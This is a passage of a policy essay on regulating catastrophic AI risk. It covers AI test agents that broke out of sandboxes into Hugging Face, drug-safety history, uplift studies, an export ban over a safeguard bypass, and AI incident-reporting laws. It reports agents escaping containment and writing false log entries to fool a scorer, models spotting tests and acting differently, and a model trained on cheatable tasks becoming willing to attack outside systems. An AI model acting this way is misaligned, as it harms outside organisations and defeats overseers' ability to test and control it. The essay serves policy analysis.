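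The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether this behaviour would occur in other conditions. The table sets out the published evidence.

| Task | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task is to hack something | Nine of UK AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5; about 700 agents at OpenAI | Over 100 times lower in OpenAI's later test |
| The agent has other work | During training at OpenAI, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke in and copied the original | UK AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing |

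If the main problem is badly secured tests, the rates in the bottom row should be close to zero even for much more capable models. If the July events were an early sign of loss of control, those rates should rise as models improve, and safeguards should lose some of their effect. Neither rate has been published. OpenAI's training example somewhat supports the second reading, but it is only one case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such cases. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks it could pass by cheating, and in simulations the model became willing to break out and attack outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations.

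Measuring the rates would take many more runs than anyone has reported. Suppose safeguards cut UK AISI's figure of 21% a hundredfold, to about one run in 480. Another 43 runs would probably show nothing, and it would take about 1,400 clean runs to rule out that rate. Even so low a rate could matter, because one agent can share what it finds with others. A hundredfold drop would still have left about seven attackers in July, and a handful of agents found the way into Hugging Face that hundreds then used.

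Developers would also have to report the total number of runs, including the uneventful ones, and repeat the same tests on each new model. Replays have their own weakness. The newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

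Training records could show whether the behaviour began in training. OpenAI found in its review that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. METR wants outside investigators to be able to analyse training data and run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model that led the attack or analyse its training data, and OpenAI told them that the model was not available to its own researchers either.

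## Tests as evidence of harm that has not occurred

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking ability. Regulators of drugs and chemicals have relied on laboratory tests for decades. They can keep a product off the market because it harmed animals in those tests, before any person is harmed or sues.

### Tar on the backs of mice

In 1953 the cancer researchers Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger published an experiment in which they painted tar from machine-smoked cigarettes on the shaved backs of mice three times a week. Of the 81 mice painted with tar, 44% developed skin cancer, and none of the mice painted with the solvent alone did. Because Wynder's team decided which mice got tar, a hidden difference between the groups was a much less likely explanation than in Doll and Hill's work, which compared people who had chosen for themselves whether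 to smoke.

In their "Frank Statement" of January 1954, the cigarette makers opened with the experiments on mice and said that scientists did not regard them as conclusive. The objection was partly fair, since a substance may affect a mouse's skin differently from a human lung. But no agency had to determine whether the results applied to people. US law did not require cigarette makers to show that their product was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained authority over cigarettes only in 2009.

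### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Drug makers do have to show that a drug is safe before selling it, because of two disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. No law required a safety test. The FDA could seize the stock only because the company called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but sales could begin if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

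In September 1960 the drugmaker Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The sedative was already on sale in many other countries. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician who reviewed the application, found the safety evidence thin. Each time she judged it incomplete, the 60-day review period restarted. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients, and she asked Merrell to show that the drug was also safe in pregnancy. Late that year doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which it caused in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

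Kelsey only had to find the company's evidence inadequate, whereas a plaintiff would have needed an injured child. She had not predicted the birth defects, and the animal tests at the time had also missed the danger, partly because rats and mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people are.

Merrell had given thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients took them, and at least 17 American children had birth defects as a result. In October 1962 Congress passed a drug bill that had been stalled until newspapers reported the story. The new law ended automatic approval, made companies prove that their drugs worked, and tightened the rules for trials.

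### What animal evidence can establish

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classes chemicals by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. It treats animal evidence as sufficient if, for example, a chemical causes tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. That alone normally makes the chemical "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It becomes "probably carcinogenic" if there is also limited evidence from people, or strong evidence that the chemical acts the same way in human cells. The top category usually requires good studies of people. The categories do not measure how often a chemical will cause cancer.

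Animal tests can also raise false alarms. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats and a 1958 law barred food additives that caused cancer in any animal. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later traced the tumours to a process in rats that probably doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

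Laboratories test whether chemicals cause cancer at very high doses, because small groups of animals can't reveal small risks. By the formula for a clean record, 50 mice without a tumour rule out only a risk above about 6%. Regulators therefore have to estimate the risk at low doses from the results at high ones, and in the US they commonly assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose. Suppose a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight gives tumours to an extra 20% of mice. A person who takes in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day gets a hundred-thousandth of that dose, so the estimated risk is 0.2 / 100,000, or 2 in a million. The assumption may be wrong, but it lets regulators estimate a probability from a laboratory result.

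### The benzene decision

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the clearest evidence came from workers exposed to much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

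The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, and that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at existing exposures. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. OSHA did not have to prove the risk with certainty and could make cautious assumptions.

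OSHA then estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million of benzene over a 45-year career would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and in 1987 it readopted the limit the Supreme Court had struck down. The limit was delayed by nine years, even though researchers could already count people the chemical had killed. The ruling interpreted only the workplace safety law, so Congress could require less proof of risk for AI, as it had for food additives.

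### What AI evaluations measure

The nearest AI equivalent to a mouse test is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Researchers give a model tasks that an attacker would need to complete, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a problem in a virology laboratory, and compare its score with human experts' scores. An uplift study measures how much a model adds to people's abilities by comparing the performance of a group given the model and the internet with that of a group given only the internet.

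Two uplift studies published in February 2026 reached very different results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone in a laboratory for eight weeks. Their tasks were modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer.

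| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, assigned at random | 57, of whom 10 alternated between the two conditions |
| Main measure | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of problems |
| Result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Ratio, with 95% interval | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

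Only nine people in the laboratory completed the three core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the first study can't rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chances. The novices with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty interval included no effect. Participants found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

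Zhang and colleagues compared the novices with experts on four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison may overstate the novices' relative ability. Even so, the contrast between the studies illustrates that knowing the answer to a laboratory question is very different from doing the work by hand. Both studies used models from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

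### From a test score to a risk

Neither kind of test gives the probability of a disaster. Suppose N people a year attempt a biological attack, each succeeds with probability p without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by RR. The expected number of extra attacks a year is

N × p × (RR − 1)

With 10 attempts a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, a relative risk (RR) of 1.4 adds 0.0004 successful attacks a year, or one every 2,500 years. An RR of 4.16 adds about 0.003 a year, or one every 320 years. With 1,000 attempts a year, an RR of 4.16 adds about one successful attack every three years. The studies offer some evidence on RR, although accuracy on biology questions is a poor proxy for success in an attack. They offer no evidence on the number of attempts (N), which depends on how many people want to kill strangers.

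The benzene test would also fit catastrophic risk poorly, because Stevens's examples concerned one person's chance of dying. If an attack that killed 1,000 Americans happened once in 320 years, the average American's chance of dying in such an attack over 45 years would be about one in 2.4 million, far below Stevens's one in a thousand. If the attack killed a million, the chance would be about one in 2,400, still below Stevens's figure. A law on catastrophic risk would therefore need to base its threshold on the probability and size of the whole event.

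How much a test proves also depends on who runs it. Drug companies run their own trials, but the FDA sees their plans in advance, receives the data and can inspect the sites. AI developers largely choose their own tests and decide how hard to push the model and what to publish. A half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is, so an evaluation is better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Even participants who try can miss what a model can do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

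Unlike a mouse in an experiment, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked AI models whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The newer Claude models also recognised the replay of the UK institute's test as a simulation. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the result is no evidence of how it will behave in real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that its engineers had written to recognise an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers uncovered this by measuring the exhaust on the road, but an equivalent test of a catastrophic capability could cause the catastrophe.

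### An export ban over a laboratory finding

In June 2026, US officials restricted access to two AI models because of a laboratory finding. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, and Mythos 5, for a small group of security partners, had fewer. Three days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

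Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the department's letter gave no details of its concern. Outside bodies and the government had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and none had found a universal method of defeating them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, although SiliconANGLE (2026) credited the finding to a British team. Anthropic repeated the tests with other models and found that much weaker ones, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

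That is an uplift argument, and if Anthropic's tests were right, the finding showed no added danger. Anthropic had an interest in that answer, but it also reported that Commerce Department researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. In public, officials focused more on the company's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had declined a White House request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

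OSHA needed nine years to defend its benzene limit, while the Commerce Department took a product away from hundreds of millions of users in three days. The difference is mostly legal, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements of public consultation and court review. But export law concerns who may receive a technology, so the order, by its wording, left Americans free to use a model that the government considered dangerous. Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos probably made the order easier to justify, and a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quoted thought the company had written the legal case against itself.

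### Federal tests under unpublished rules

Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed an order on testing models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not provide for tests of biological misuse or loss of control.

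The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Officials were reviewing models before the detailed rules existed. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's debut in July.

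Officials finished the rules around 1 August and decided not to publish them. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the rules leave out open models, whose files anyone can download, and do not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The signers of the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute.

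The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July and messages telling developers which partners could have early access. The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds by 6 November.

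There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. The case for hiding what the rules require is much weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, because the centres don't depend on developers for money. The FDA, by comparison, publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. If an approved AI model later caused a disaster, survivors might not be able to find out what the government's tests had shown.

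### Should developers have to prove safety first?

Thalidomide is the best argument for an approval rule, which keeps a product off the market while its safety is in doubt and makes the company that knows most about it pay for the tests. Nobody has to be injured first or guess the danger correctly in advance. The rule would also work where damages don't, because even a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe would need an official's approval before release. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

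The difficulty is deciding what would count as proof. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use at a stated dose, and accepts some harm if the benefits are greater, but a general AI model has no fixed use. Anthropic also doubts that any developer can now build safeguards that nobody can get round, so requiring perfect safeguards would stop every release. A workable rule might require less of models that perform poorly on tests of dangerous tasks and strong safeguards for those that perform well, though it would still depend on the quality of the tests.

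Delay harms people too, though its victims are harder to identify. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Officials may face public anger for approving a dangerous drug, but they seldom hear about the patients who died because a useful one was delayed. With AI, a long wait could also keep new models from the people who defend hospitals and power grids against hackers. The White House objects more broadly that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to a statement quoted by PBS.

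Approval also gives officials power over companies they may dislike. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses, which made the June order look to some like punishment. Published criteria and a separate assessor would reduce the danger of retaliation, and a court could then check a refusal against the criteria.

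An approval rule that applied only at release would miss dangers that arise during testing. Thalidomide harmed American children although the FDA had not approved it, because Merrell was handing it out as a trial. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI had not released. Drug companies must now submit their plans to the FDA before they test a new drug on people. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show, before testing a powerful model, how they would contain and monitor it.

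## Laws that require disclosure before harm

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe and to report certain incidents to the state. No US state requires developers to get approval before they test or release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains why these states chose disclosure. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may be wrong by the time it takes effect, but waiting to regulate leaves the public exposed. Disclosure laws are meant to produce the evidence that legislators need to write better rules.

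### Three laws with one design

California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. New York's RAISE Act, which the state rewrote in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions as SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the three laws together as a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states.

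The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do if it could, and how they respond to incidents. They must also publish a report with each new model, including the results of their risk assessments. In California, they also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

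The laws leave the content of the framework largely to the developer. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. However, a developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

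| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

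State attorneys general enforce these laws. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

Illinois's law differs from California's mainly in requiring an audit. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent firm to check whether it has complied with the law, and must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. This could help plaintiffs after a disaster, because they would know that the report existed and that the company had no excuse for destroying it.

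### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term the same way. Within days of OpenAI admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the event with that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The table follows their analysis. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

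| Category of incident | What the laws require | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of a model's weights | Death or bodily injury as a result | No injury |
| A catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below the threshold |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury as a result | No injury |
| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Disputed |

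Three of the four categories therefore require that somebody has already been harmed, although the laws are meant to warn officials in advance. A government would learn of 50 deaths without a required report. According to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), legislators narrowed the California bill before passing it, limiting the reporting of hacking incidents to cases of physical harm.

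The deception category does not require an injury, but it has several conditions that must all be met, and a lawyer could contest each one. Arnold and Llerena could not tell in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The false log entries outside investigators reported in August strengthened the case for deception, but OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which measures performance and is not a control or a monitor.

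OpenAI has a weaker argument that SB 53's exception for tests applies. The exception covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

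Arnold and Llerena thought the increased risk of catastrophe would be the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in was far from causing mass casualties. A prosecutor could answer by quoting the outside investigator who called the break-in a major warning shot.

Suppose a company lawyer puts the chance of proving deception at 70%, the chance that the exception doesn't apply at 80%, and the chance of proving a materially higher risk at 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that the incident was reportable is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 17%. The lawyer would tell the company that it probably doesn't have to report the incident, although two of the three conditions are each likely to hold. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can settle such questions without the information a report is supposed to provide.

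California officials agreed that SB 53 did not apply to the hack. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed also fell outside SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the hack. At the 10 August hearing, an Anthropic manager, Kyla Guru, described the company's search of its test records, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Legislators got that account because they invited her; SB 53 had not required Anthropic to give it.

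No state appears to have amended the definition since. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that OpenAI wanted a stronger law. Newsom's office told critics that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated, but the law's yearly review concerns which models and companies it covers, not which incidents they must report. In November Ziosi still listed fuller incident reporting among the fixes California needed. Unless legislators act first, New York and Illinois will start enforcing the same wording in January.

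### What happens to a report

Even if an incident had to be reported, the report would be very short. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena write that to judge an event like the one in July, officials would need to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI could have filed a truthful four-part report without mentioning the alerts its staff had received in May and June.

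The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review it. That office or the attorney general may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain it under California's public records law, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and the quarterly risk summaries.

The public will get a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out company names. The first is due on 1 January 2027. An August copy of the state's list of required reports, the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows nothing filed yet. Since officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not count, the summary could list no incidents for 2026. An empty summary would be as hard to interpret as a developer's silence,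 and it could also result from a narrow reading of the definition. If the summary covers only one or two incidents, the office will have to remove most of the detail, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could guess which one was involved.

In the Minnesota archive, researchers can compare a company's private papers with its public statements. SB 53 makes only the public statements available, in the form of dated frameworks and model reports that a later plaintiff could quote. The private records stay with the state and the company. Their exemption from the records law applies only to requests made to the state, so it doesn't prevent a judge from ordering a company to hand over its own copy to someone who already has a valid claim.

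### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

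OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It considered the safeguards necessary only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods. Fortune reported that California's justice department would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The dispute exposes a weakness in holding companies to rules they write themselves. Precise promises are easier to break, and the breach is easier to prove, so a developer that fears penalties has a reason to write a vaguer framework next time. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year and publish their reasons for any material change, so outsiders can at least see when a promise is weakened. But the Future of Life Institute found, according to KQED, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all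 weakened or dropped promises to pause development, and publicity did not stop them.

No penalty under SB 53 has become public. After the Hugging Face break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

### The European Union's stronger powers

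The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights. Harm must still occur before a report is due, but it can be far less than 50 deaths. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

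The Commission can also demand documents and test models itself. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). It can restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation.

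The Commission may soon use those powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers think the companies have a good defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. However, this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they never meant to test anything in the real world, and the Commission can reply that the companies' agents broke into real organisations. The exemption also protects OpenAI's unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

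Reports to the Commission are confidential, so Europe has no public archive either. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the Commission share information with foreign governments that agree to protect it. American officials might therefore learn more about an incident at a San Francisco company from the Commission than from California's government.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Two bills in the House of Representatives would broaden the definition of an incident, but they treat the resulting reports very differently. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted in June, covers only reporting. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July and also covers frameworks, audits and emergency orders. Its sponsor is the Republican Jay Obernolte, and it has five original cosponsors, according to Ripon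 Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table's entries on Hugging Face are judgements about how each text would apply.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Would it cover the Hugging Face break-in? | Probably, as unauthorised access and evasion of safeguards | Probably, as loss of control, which no longer requires an injury |
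| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
| Who would see the reports | The Commerce Department, which would inform congressional leaders | The Commerce Department and any state attorney general who opts in |
| Could an injured person use a report in court? | No | The bill has no general ban |
| Effect on state laws | No general override | Overrides state rules on AI risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

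Moran's bill comes closest to the way nuclear regulators treat near misses. It covers serious incidents that were reasonably likely to happen and were averted only by luck or an outsider's actions. The UK institute's worst case might qualify, because a project's maintainer, rather than any Anthropic safeguard, stopped Mythos 5 from adding harmful code. The bill exempts behaviour that a test was designed to produce, unless the model would probably behave the same way in ordinary use.

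In exchange, Moran's bill would give the companies strong legal protection. Nobody could obtain a report in discovery or use it as evidence against the developer, and the government could not use the information to regulate the company, except to enforce the reporting rule or respond to a danger. A plaintiff could still prove the same facts from other sources. NASA offers pilots a similar bargain, but it protects an individual who reports their own mistake, while the bill would protect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

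The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verification organisations to assess the largest developers at least every six months. Those developers would have to publish redacted copies of the assessments. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could dispute whether agents that escaped a test and later stopped on command had ever been out of control.

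The bill's main drawback is that it would override state laws. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas the override covers. The word "new" leaves some doubt about existing laws, but the bill forbids states to enforce such rules as well as to adopt them, so it would probably override SB 53 and the Illinois audits. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill has no time limit. It would not override general laws that don't single out AI developers, so state suits over deceptive business practices could continue.

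A Senate draft reported in September would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that the bill uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as the state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before it could block a model. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the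 wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. The evaluators could notice incidents that a company had missed or chosen to label as something else, a problem that state reporting laws leave open. David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had criticised Anthropic in June, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would be shaping the rules to suit itself.

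### Would developers look less hard?

A duty to report what a company finds may discourage it from looking. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic discovered its own break-ins only by searching old records. If a search has a 30% chance of finding an incident whose disclosure would cost the company $50 million in lost business, the search has an expected cost of $15 million. The company can avoid that cost by not searching, and a larger fine for failing to report would make no difference because the company would have nothing to report.

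Legislators could require the search itself, but the fine would have to be large enough to make companies comply. A single $1 million penalty would not outweigh a $15 million loss, even if the state were certain to catch the company. With a fine of $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, the company would do better to search if the violation was likely to last more than 15 days.

Anthropic's conduct in July counts somewhat against the objection, since it searched voluntarily and published what it found. But OpenAI had just admitted something worse, which made disclosure less damaging for Anthropic, and no law required Anthropic to report the results. Arnold and Llerena accept that the problem is real and suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't escape the duty by testing badly. They also suggest that companies report on a regular schedule instead of just before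 a release, when there is pressure to hurry. Removing names from the reports would make honesty less risky, but it would also make it harder to hold any one company responsible.

### Who checks what the companies disclose?

Nuclear operators report their failures partly because a government inspector works at every plant. SB 53 has no equivalent. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not.

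AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Such a requirement holds developers to commitments that many had already made voluntarily. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but it assumes someone can tell when a company breaks a commitment. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating, but the group had no way to inspect the safeguards.

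The Illinois audits would help with that, within limits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, although the law requires checks for conflicts of interest. The auditor decides whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring its verification organisations to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet estimate that risk with much confidence, so two competent assessors might reach opposite answers. The bill would also make licensed assessors immune from suits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without that protection, but with it a careless assessor would have little to fear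 except losing its licence. Illinois developers will not have to hire their first auditors until 2028.

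## Deception suits and subpoenas by state officials

California officials decided in August that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the state's AI safety law. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it anyway under two much older laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without enough safeguards. Bonta could sue under these laws without a victim, and the break-in had physically injured nobody.

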